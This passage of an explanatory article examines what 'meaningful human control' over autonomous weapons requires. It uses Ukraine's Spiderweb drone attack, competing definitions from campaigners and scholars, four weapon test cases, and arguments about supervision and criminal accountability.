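# Meaningful human control over weapons: minimum rules for human involvement and the centaur model of human-machine teams

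## How weapons select targets and where people take part

Meaningful human control over weapons is the principle that people should take an informed and effective part in decisions to use force, rather than just approve what a machine has already decided. Most states and campaigners in the UN talks on autonomous weapons endorse it in some form, but they disagree about what it requires. Some want a rule that sets the minimum a person must do in any attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof instead proposes that no interpretation of "control" may weaken the protections in the laws of war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, thinks human control and automation are a false choice, because humans and machines can work as a team. These positions all concern particular moments in an attack, so an example of an attack helps explain them.

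### One attack from start to finish

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) flew small explosive drones into bombers parked at Russian airbases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. People and software alternated in carrying out the operation, which the SBU named Spiderweb.

People selected the targets before any drone left the ground. Finding them took longest. Planning ran for about 18 months, and CEPA, a think tank on European security, infers from the long preparation that the planners combined satellite images, intercepted signals and local informants. The planners also chose where to hit each aircraft. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that SBU teams studied Soviet-era bombers in Ukrainian aviation museums to find their weak points. The head of the SBU, Vasyl Maliuk, told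 reporters that his priority was the fuel tanks, according to UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*. He added that on the morning of the attack, each pilot was assigned one aircraft to strike and given a terrain model and a route.

Hired Russian drivers parked trucks near the bases without knowing that the wooden cabins on board held drones. Operators opened the cabin roofs remotely, and 117 drones took off, by Ukraine's count. Software then did much of the flying. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, steadied the drones and flew them along preset routes. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), it kept them on course even when pilots briefly lost the signal.

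Accounts differ about whether pilots or software controlled the drones over the last few hundred metres. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Weaver concludes from the released video that pilots took manual control at the final waypoint. The drones fly at about 10 metres per second, although their frames can manage 40, and one lands on a wing, both of which fit a person flying over a slow network connection. He adds that a fully autonomous force would have had no reason to space out its launches, because it could have overwhelmed the defenders by sending up 20 drones at once. The SBU, however, stated that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to finish the mission along a planned route, with each warhead going off on contact with a designated target. The defence-intelligence company Janes quotes that statement in *Operation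 Spiderweb* (2025) but still judges manual control likely for the final approach. CSIS finds no public confirmation of autonomous strikes.

The video cannot resolve the question because it reached Ukraine over the same link that the pilots used. A drone that lost this link would have sent no video of what it did next.

People again assessed the damage, and they disagreed. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claims in *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* that 41 aircraft were destroyed. Janes compared the video with satellite images from before and after the attack and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. US officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A commander who relies on the lowest figure may attack an aircraft again when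 one who relies on the highest would consider it destroyed.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The debate over autonomous weapons is mainly about two steps in this sequence, selecting a target and attacking it, which diplomats call the critical functions. The term appears in the titles of the chair's papers for the UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will collects these papers in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

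The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and "engage" (attack) targets without further human action. The UN expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The two definitions are similar despite the extra verb, because the department defines target selection as identifying a target for attack. Neither wording binds states internationally. The UN group adopted its draft only provisionally, and a review conference in November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

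Almost everything else about a weapon can be automatic without making it autonomous in this sense. An autopilot compares a drone's position with its programmed route and corrects the difference, and this calculation is the same whatever is at the end of the route. The U.S. Department of Defense still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, ranks them, times the shot and steers the weapon in, provided that an operator decides which targets to attack.

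On this test, a drone that lost its signal and homed in on the aircraft assigned to its pilot that morning was attacking a target selected by a human. If its software had instead compared the parked aircraft and picked one, the machine would have selected the target, even with the same camera and computer. The SBU's phrase about a designated target fits the first case better. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes the drones as more capable, able to identify and prioritise targets themselves, but it also describes operators making the final selection.

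People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop can watch and veto attacks. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these roles to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a person in the loop does not attack, but one with a person on the loop does. A human-supervised weapon therefore still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

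The categories blur in two places, and the first is the size of the target that a person selects. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected the tanks they hit.

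There is also a gap between what a weapon can do and what its users let it do. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. The same aircraft can therefore fall into different categories depending on its software settings and standing orders, and an outsider could not tell which category applied by looking at the hardware.

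Some disagreements about whether autonomous weapons exist yet come from different definitions of autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, holds that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. It defines such a drone as one that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition is much less demanding, and an Israeli radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s arguably meets it.

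### Software that only proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. The best-known American example is Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest, because analysts had more footage than they could watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, says that the algorithm brings up targets and humans decide what to do with them. An approved target then goes to a pilot, a gun crew or a drone team, who may have their own approval step.

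CSIS analysts think this boundary is out of date. They argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can do so without an operator, wherever it runs. Software that waits for approval would not count. Their argument follows from the Pentagon's own definition, which depends on the human role rather than the machine's form. They count three to six people behind a single drone strike in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decision, and they regard software as the only way to reduce that number. Replacing these people may also remove someone who would have noticed a mistake.

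The kind of software also affects how easily people can explain a weapon's choice of target. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, the US Navy's and Army's air defences, follow rules that engineers wrote for when to treat an object as a threat. A given input yields a given output, and investigators can trace the reason after an accident. These systems have still had fatal accidents, so being able to read the rules doesn't guarantee that they are good. Trained software instead adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples that engineers provide. No one writes down the resulting rule, and often no one can work it out afterwards.

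Trained software can sort through scenes too varied for hand-written rules, such as those with half-hidden vehicles on the ground, but it tends to fail when conditions differ from its training examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. The model may assign as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones, leaving the operator with no warning on the screen.

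### The legal rules that every attack must meet

The laws of war apply to an attack whatever mix of people and software carries it out. Three rules govern the choice of targets.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to use force only against fighters and military objects. For example, they may attack a bomber on an airbase but not an airliner at the civilian terminal across the runway.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may destroy a bomber even if the attack is expected to break windows in a nearby village, but may not flatten an occupied apartment block to destroy one truck.

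Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing when to strike and calling off the strike if the facts change. The Spiderweb trucks, for example, self-destructed after the launch. Anyone planning such an attack must do what is feasible to get the hired drivers clear.

All three depend on facts that can change between the order and the impact. One response is to restrict weapons that act some time after a person last looked. The UN expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A drone that may search for ten minutes over one valley is less likely to encounter something unexpected than one that may roam for a day.

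A fourth duty applies before any battle. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review each new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a review when it buys or modifies autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Reviewing modifications matters because an update can change how a weapon recognises its targets. Lawyers reviewing a radar-hunting drone, for example, would ask whether it can tell an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport and, if not, where a military could lawfully use it.

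### Four test cases

Four weapons or systems cover most of the human roles in dispute.

The first example is a guided missile that has a person in the loop only until launch. For each launch, the operator picks out a particular tank or aircraft, decides that it is a lawful target and fires. The missile then steers itself, and if it is a "fire and forget" model, the operator cannot intervene. Some of these missiles switch on their sensors only in flight. With these, the operator must choose when and in what direction to launch so that the area the sensor will scan contains, as far as possible, only the intended target.

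The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles (the land-based C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, derives from it). Because an attack may leave only seconds to respond, the crew decides beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode, based on what it knows about the threat and nearby friendly aircraft. In that mode the gun detects, tracks and fires at whatever meets its criteria. The crew watches and can order it to stop, and this is the standard example of a person "on the loop".

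Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. It finds radars by their emissions. The people who launch it choose the area, the time and the kind of signal it seeks, using what they know about which radars operate there. They do not choose the individual radar, may not know whether one will be switched on, and are out of the loop from launch. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The distinction between a specific group and a general class supports that reading, since "any radar of this type in this area" describes a class.

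In the last case, an analyst approves or rejects targets that software has listed. The analyst may look at the imagery behind an entry, compare it with other intelligence or ask a colleague, depending on the procedure and the time available. Other people then carry out the strike, perhaps with an ordinary bomb that contains no targeting software. No attack on a listed target goes ahead without the analyst's approval, so the analyst is in the loop, like the operator who launches the missile. Unlike that operator, who starts with a target, the analyst starts with the software's list and has to look elsewhere for anything it left out.

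## What meaningful human control means

The term "in the loop" covers both an analyst who has an hour to study the original imagery and one who has ten seconds to read one line on a screen. It doesn't specify what the analyst knows when deciding, or whether they could realistically do anything except agree. Campaigners introduced "meaningful human control" to cover these conditions, and people have disputed what it means ever since.

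### Where the phrase came from

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK group that works to limit the harm weapons do. The group shares its name with the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons. It had noticed an inconsistency in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when its forces may fire.

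Both statements can be true if "human control" is defined loosely enough. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a weapon that does everything else alone is under human control in some sense. To rule out that reading, the group proposed that operators and planners must have adequate information, including why any particular object was proposed as a target. It also proposed that a person must take a positive action to start the attack and that those responsible must answer for the outcome.

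Two premises support the idea of meaningful human control, and both appear in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). First, no state is likely to defend a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting back to anyone. Second, a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is not exercising meaningful control. The political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes put these premises more abstractly in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They write that people broadly consider force without any human control unacceptable, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in a substantive sense.

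Both premises describe extremes that hardly anyone defends, so they settle less than they seem to. The one about uncontrolled force is also a common opinion stated without argument. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) finds the opposite extreme just as easy, since a well-trained, well-informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is clearly in control. Most of the hard cases lie in between. Her example is cyber defence, where attacks arrive faster than anyone can approve a response, so requiring approval of each one would itself be dangerous.

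The phrase spread quickly anyway. In May 2014, governments met in Geneva for their first talks on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions as the main common ground at those talks. According to the Arms Control Association, Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had called for a moratorium on the weapons a year earlier, saw a lot of interest in keeping such control over each attack. A US official replied that it was "premature" to consider where the talks might lead.

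### Three lists of conditions

Attempts to define the phrase soon followed. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC (2014), an association of experts who want limits on military robots, presented its minimum conditions at the same Geneva meeting. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre instead looked at how militaries already use weapons and asked what control consists of there. Article 36 (2016) then expanded its early list to four elements, which Roff and Moyes explain in more detail.

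| What the item concerns | ICRAC | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's knowledge | Full awareness of the target area, including any change since planning | Enough information about target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | Accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context |
| The decision and the time for it | Active thought about the attack, with enough time to deliberate; a means of stopping it rapidly | An informed, conscious decision; no minimum time and no power to stop | Timely judgement and action; a potential for timely intervention |
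| The machine's reliability | No item | Design and testing that ensure effective control, plus training for operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
| Accountability | No item | No separate item; it follows from informed decisions | Accountability "to a certain standard" |

The largest disagreement is over how much a person must know. ICRAC demands "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre consider this unrealistic. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, the decision may take seconds, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control because the pilot, unlike the person who presses a button when a light comes on, combines the sensor data with what he or she knows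 about the weapon and the wider situation.

Article 36 does not require users to have full awareness, but it specifies things they must understand, including the weapon's target profile (the sensor readings it treats as a target) and what else might match it. Article 36 (2014) gives the example of sensor-fuzed weapons, which scan an area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, so they might match. The group complained that neither the makers nor the states fielding these weapons had published which civilian objects would match.

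ICRAC is again the strictest on time, since it wants both room to deliberate and a way to abort. Horowitz and Scharre include neither. They argue that such conditions would outlaw weapons that armies have long accepted, since even a thrown rock can't be recalled. Article 36 makes the need for intervention depend on how long the weapon operates. What a commander knew at launch goes out of date, so a weapon that runs for hours may need an off switch even if one that flies for seconds does not. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they let another system intervene. That makes sense for very fast machines, but it also means a machine could stop another machine with no person involved at that moment.

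Only two of the lists cover the technology. ICRAC's conditions describe a commander and would be the same for any weapon, but ICRAC does worry about unpredictable machines elsewhere in its statement. Article 36 calls a weapon predictable if it responds in expected ways, reliable if it rarely fails and its failures do not cause outcomes its users should avoid, and transparent if its users can understand how it works. Predictability also depends on where the weapon is used. A longer or wider search means less control, although a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

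Accountability is an awkward part of a definition of control, because holding someone responsible for a weapon does not give them any power over it. Crootof warns that an uninformed button-presser is likely to become a scapegoat. Roff and Moyes defend including accountability because people who expect consequences take more care over design, maintenance and orders before an attack. It therefore supports control, but only if the other elements are present. Horowitz and Scharre reach a similar position for a different reason, since they expect accountability to follow once people make informed decisions.

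The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a list that overlaps with all of these. It includes predictability, supervision and an ability to intervene, but the ICRC puts more weight on restricting the weapon's tasks, types of target, surroundings, operating time and range of movement. Such limits are easier to write into an order than a requirement for awareness. All of the lists still contain vague terms. Crootof observes that states that adopted Horowitz and Scharre's version would argue about "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

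### Control over what, and by whom

Article 36's phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Others dropped the last three words. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists what the shorter phrase might mean: control over the weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The choice can change whether a weapon counts as under human control. A Phalanx crew controls the weapon because it can stop the gun, but in automatic mode the crew does not carry out the critical functions. Whether the crew controls each attack depends on whether an attack is one burst at one missile or the whole period in automatic mode.

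Article 36 ties human control to individual attacks because the laws of war set duties at that level. The duties to verify a target and to cancel a strike fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must be human, and they must judge a specific objective in the circumstances at the time. Speaking for the group, Nash (2014) told diplomats in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that commanders must make these judgements case by case. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new judgement.

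However, nobody has fixed how large an attack can be. Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but it mainly fears that autonomy will stretch the term. If a military sent up drones that could search a province for a week and called the week a single attack, one legal judgement at the start would satisfy the rule, even though the commander could not know who would be driving through the province on day five. The group wants a requirement for human control partly to limit what counts as one attack, but its definition of that control depends on the term "attack", which is just as unsettled.

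A related dispute is over which level of command must exercise meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a commander who sends a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. Control could lie with the senior officer who set the rules of engagement, the local commander who approved the mission, or the soldier who has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. They regard each decision as significant and do not say which level is required. They also accept that people can divide the work. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who chose it, provided that each person answers for their own part and nobody trusts the others blindly.

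Roff and Moyes are less flexible. They require control at the tactical level, where individual attacks take place, and do not accept a general's approval of a campaign as a substitute. This is because, as Article 36 argues, a large operation can look acceptable as a whole while containing strikes that would each be illegal. This is a persuasive argument for having someone examine the facts at the tactical level, but it does not show that one person has to know everything. Roff and Moyes themselves expect different people to maintain the weapon, gather the information and make the decision.

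The hardest of these disputes is whether programming counts as human control, because if it does, every working weapon is under human control. According to an account that Crootof cites, a US delegate at the 2014 meeting implied that people control autonomous weapons because they create them and are responsible for their programming. Article 36 replies that machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon that fires at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process, and a person has to judge whether that process is lawful at that place and time. Claiming that a program can make this judgement in advance means giving up the case-by-case approach.

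The group accepts that programming can contribute to control. The British Brimstone anti-tank missile compares radar returns with a stored target signature, and its users can program it to accept targets only inside a designated box. People choose both the signature and the box, which limit what the missile can hit. Article 36 reports that this was not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact and the missile needed additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final target selection. The same programmed limits may therefore be adequate against tanks in open country but inadequate where fighters and civilians mix. Roff and Moyes still list how far a program can embody human control as a matter for negotiation.

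### Judgement, control and context

The word "meaningful" matters less to Article 36, the group that coined the phrase, than to its critics. The group lists "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives, and its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls "meaningful" a placeholder for content that states have yet to agree. It still prefers "meaningful" because it thinks the word brings in wider concerns about human dignity, whereas "appropriate" ties the standard to the context and "sufficient" suggests a bare minimum. UNIDIR adds that an exact definition may be unnecessary, since the laws of war already ban weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" without defining that term.

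The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy introduced it in 2012, and the 2023 version keeps it. The change from "control" to "judgment" matters more than the change from "meaningful" to "appropriate", because a person can finish judging before launch. A commander who studies the intelligence and sends a Harpy over a known air-defence site has exercised judgement, although nobody can then affect which radar it hits. A person who only presses the button controls whether the weapon fires but has exercised no judgement. Article 36 describes control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the machine, so an attack needs both.

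The American wording also sets a requirement for design. Under the 2012 text, as quoted by UNIDIR, weapons must "allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate judgement. A weapon could be designed to meet that standard and still be used by a crew with no time to exercise judgement. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, so anyone applying the standard could argue that very little judgement is appropriate for some tasks.

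The UN expert group's rolling text uses a third formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It requires both judgement and control, so it would not be enough to think carefully before launching an uncontrollable weapon, or to control a weapon without thinking. But "context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary, so a state could accept the formula and say that shooting down missiles at sea calls for much less human involvement than bombing a town. Article 36 would probably agree with that example, because it also relates control to area, duration and surroundings. The UN formula does not set a minimum level of involvement that applies in every context.

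### Tracking and tracing

All of these definitions assume that it is clear what it means to control something. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, disagreed and turned to the literature on free will. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. The theory requires that the process behind an action respond to strong reasons for doing otherwise, and that the process be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone in danger fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the second condition, because the reasons belong to somebody else.

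The Delft philosophers treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to the whole process. The first becomes "tracking", which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take their test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Suppose a commander wants to attack a site only if no children are present. A system that tracks this reason would detect children if they were there, not report them if they were absent, and act accordingly in both cases.

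A system's record of correct answers is therefore not enough. The philosophers describe an image classifier that had distinguished wolves from huskies without error before it was found to rely on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. A targeting system could pass its tests in the same way, by relying on a feature that happened to accompany enemy vehicles during the trials.

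According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas tracking is about whether the machine's behaviour stays aligned with the controller's reasons and goals. An operator with a joystick and a misleading video feed has causal control of a weapon but may hit what they meant to avoid. In the tracking sense, a weapon that nobody is operating could be under control if it reliably did what its commander had reason to want.

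The ownership requirement becomes "tracing". For every action of the system, at least one person who designs or uses it must be able to understand what it can do and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the standard example, a drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. The weapon is not under meaningful human control because no one person both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

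This account agrees with critics of autonomous weapons that present-day robots cannot track what the laws of war require, so letting them start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment fails its test for meaningful human control. But it rejects the view, held by Peter Asaro and others, that somebody must always make a decision close to the time of each attack. Good targeting procedures could be enough in principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that they are enough at present, since a commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's behaviour in that battlespace, the risk of enemy tampering and the crew's training. Simplifying the surroundings can also help. They suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a weapon could similarly be restricted to empty sea.

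Their account also separates control from lawfulness. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can meet both conditions, because the weapon's behavior reflects the commander's reasons and the blame is easy to assign. Meaningful human control therefore cannot be a complete test of whether an attack is acceptable.

The weak point of tracking is the word "relevant". The philosophers concede that people who accept the condition may disagree about whose reasons count and which ones. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that even a settled list of reasons may not favour one option. He borrows the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Proportionality seems to have this problem too,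 since Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can state where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies. Programmers could pick a number for a weapon to apply, but the reasons the weapon is supposed to track would not determine that number.

### The definitions applied to the four test cases

ICRAC comments on the Phalanx, and Horowitz and Scharre discuss fire-and-forget missiles and automatic defences. The other entries in the table come from applying each definition's wording to the case.

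| Is there meaningful human control? | ICRAC | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | No: nobody can stop it after launch | Yes, if a trained operator understands the target and the missile | Probably: a person chose the target and the flight is short | Yes, if the operator understands the missile and it keeps to the chosen target |
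| Phalanx in automatic mode | Not on the stated conditions, but possibly acceptable in defence | Yes: the crew sets the rules, activates the gun and supervises it | Probably, if each activation is short enough to be one attack | Yes, where whatever meets the gun's criteria really is a threat |
| Harpy | No | Only if the launchers know enough about the radars in the area | Doubtful, and more so with a larger area or longer flight | Only where the signal reliably marks a military radar |
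| Analyst approving a software list | Depends on time, awareness of the target area and power to stop the strike | Depends on whether the analyst can judge that the strike is lawful | Depends also on how well the analyst understands the software | Depends on whether someone understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility |

The definitions differ most on the missile, and only over whether the operator must be able to stop the attack. ICRAC requires this, while under the other definitions a competent decision at launch can be enough if the missile will arrive before much has changed.

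ICRAC's treatment of the Phalanx is odd given its own conditions. The crew has only seconds to respond, so it cannot deliberate about each incoming missile. ICRAC nevertheless says such guns may be acceptable in defence, because they repeat a few fixed actions in uncluttered surroundings, pose little risk to civilians and are constantly watched by people who can shut them down. Most of those reasons concern the machine and the place, which the conditions do not mention. In practice, ICRAC seems to reason more like Article 36 than its conditions suggest.

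Horowitz and Scharre avoid this problem because they count at least 30 countries with automatic defences and hold that a workable definition must allow for weapons whose use is uncontroversial. But a definition built this way can hardly ever be used to fault an accepted weapon. If crews had long been using a defensive gun with too little understanding of it, their use would tend to meet a definition based on that practice.

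For the Harpy, the answer depends mostly on intelligence about the area. If the launchers know that the only radars of that type within range belong to enemy air defences, they may have enough information to meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard. But the drone responds to a radar's signal, not its military use. Like the classifier that looked for snow, it is right only as long as the signal comes from a radar in military use. Article 36 also objects that a machine may not set its own military objective. The launchers chose a kind of radar and a place to look, and whether that amounts to choosing a specific objective is the same question that arose over the size of an attack.

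The analyst's case differs because it does not depend on any feature of the weapon. Article 36's 2013 requirement to know why an object has been proposed as a target applies directly, and an analyst cannot meet it if the software gives no reasons. Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on choices that other people have made and are accountable for, but a ranking algorithm cannot be held accountable. In Kozlovski's civilian parallel, a manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of biased software whose reasoning he cannot see. He can explain why he followed the advice but not why the software gave it, so he does little more than pass it on. An analyst who can open the imagery and reject an entry is in a better position. But under every one of these definitions, an analyst with six entries to check in a shift could have meaningful control while another with six hundred, using the same software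 and written procedure, does not.

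## Why human control is thought to be required

How much control an analyst needs over a list of six hundred targets depends on what the analyst is there to do. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a person should catch the weapon's errors, answer for the outcome and make the decision to take a life. The arguments for these three roles are independent, and each has a different weak point.

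### A person to catch errors

The fail-safe argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians.
2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes make mistakes that a competent person would notice.
3. A person supervising the weapon would notice enough of these mistakes in time to prevent harm.
4. Attackers must therefore keep a person in that position where feasible.

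Step 1 is the existing rule on precautions. In support of step 2, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers searched for inputs that would fool image-recognition software, and made it mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Software doesn't perceive a scene as people do, so a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall could still make some that no soldier would. Both examples are old, and newer software may get them right. But step 2 holds as long as some errors of this kind remain, and an enemy has a strong reason to search for them.

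Step 3 is much more doubtful. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, collects the evidence against it in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Supervisors tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for signs that it is wrong. The studies he cites found this in experts and novices, both individually and in teams, and warning people that the machine might be wrong did not prevent it. More reliable machines make the problem worse, because people stop checking a machine that is almost always right.

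Other operators trust the machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from the ship's Aegis system, which showed the aircraft climbing. Supervisors also cannot watch a screen intently for hours. If they relax until the weapon picks a target, they must switch abruptly from low to high mental effort, and people make many errors when they do that.

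Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this. They write that automation bias is worse when a person can only override choices the machine has already made, and that faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality. They recommend software that explains why it proposes a target, and training in how the software fails. Heller doubts that anything will let one person follow a swarm of drones all selecting targets at once.

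His evidence is a stronger objection to relying on a supervisor than to having one. Someone who can only veto attacks cannot directly cause a wrongful one. A supervisor who trusts the machine too much adds nothing, and one who trusts it too little stops a justified attack, which could lead to deaths on a ship with a missile approaching. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, decided to fire. Even a useless supervisor can do harm indirectly, though, if their presence reassures a commander who then sends the weapon somewhere it should not go.

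Heller would replace control with "meaningful human certification", a phrase he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would have time to think and would not be exhausted or afraid.

However, certification cannot deal with changes after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can move a mobile radar from empty country to a site near a school, and the newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, adds in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that a weapon's test results may not hold in new conditions. Certifiers could shorten the flight or shrink the search area, leaving less for a supervisor to catch.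 Militaries could also combine certification with human supervision.

### A person to answer for the outcome

The accountability argument has five steps:

1. When an attack seriously violates the laws of war, some individual should face criminal responsibility.
2. International criminal law convicts only people who acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly.
3. An autonomous weapon can commit such a violation without anyone having acted wilfully.
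4. If a person had kept meaningful control of the attack, a court could convict that person.
5. People must therefore keep control.

Human Rights Watch (2015) defends step 1 by arguing that punishment deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps avoid collective blame.

Crootof explains the legal gap in *War Torts* (2016) with an imaginary unmanned vessel that patrols a set area and torpedoes anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. The law can hold responsible a programmer who intended this, or a commander who knew the vessel could not tell cruise ships from warships and sent it into a busy shipping lane anyway. The gap arises when the vessel had passed its tests, the commander used it as intended and nobody foresaw the error. Crootof expects such cases to occur because complex systems with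 closely linked parts eventually fail in ways no one predicted.

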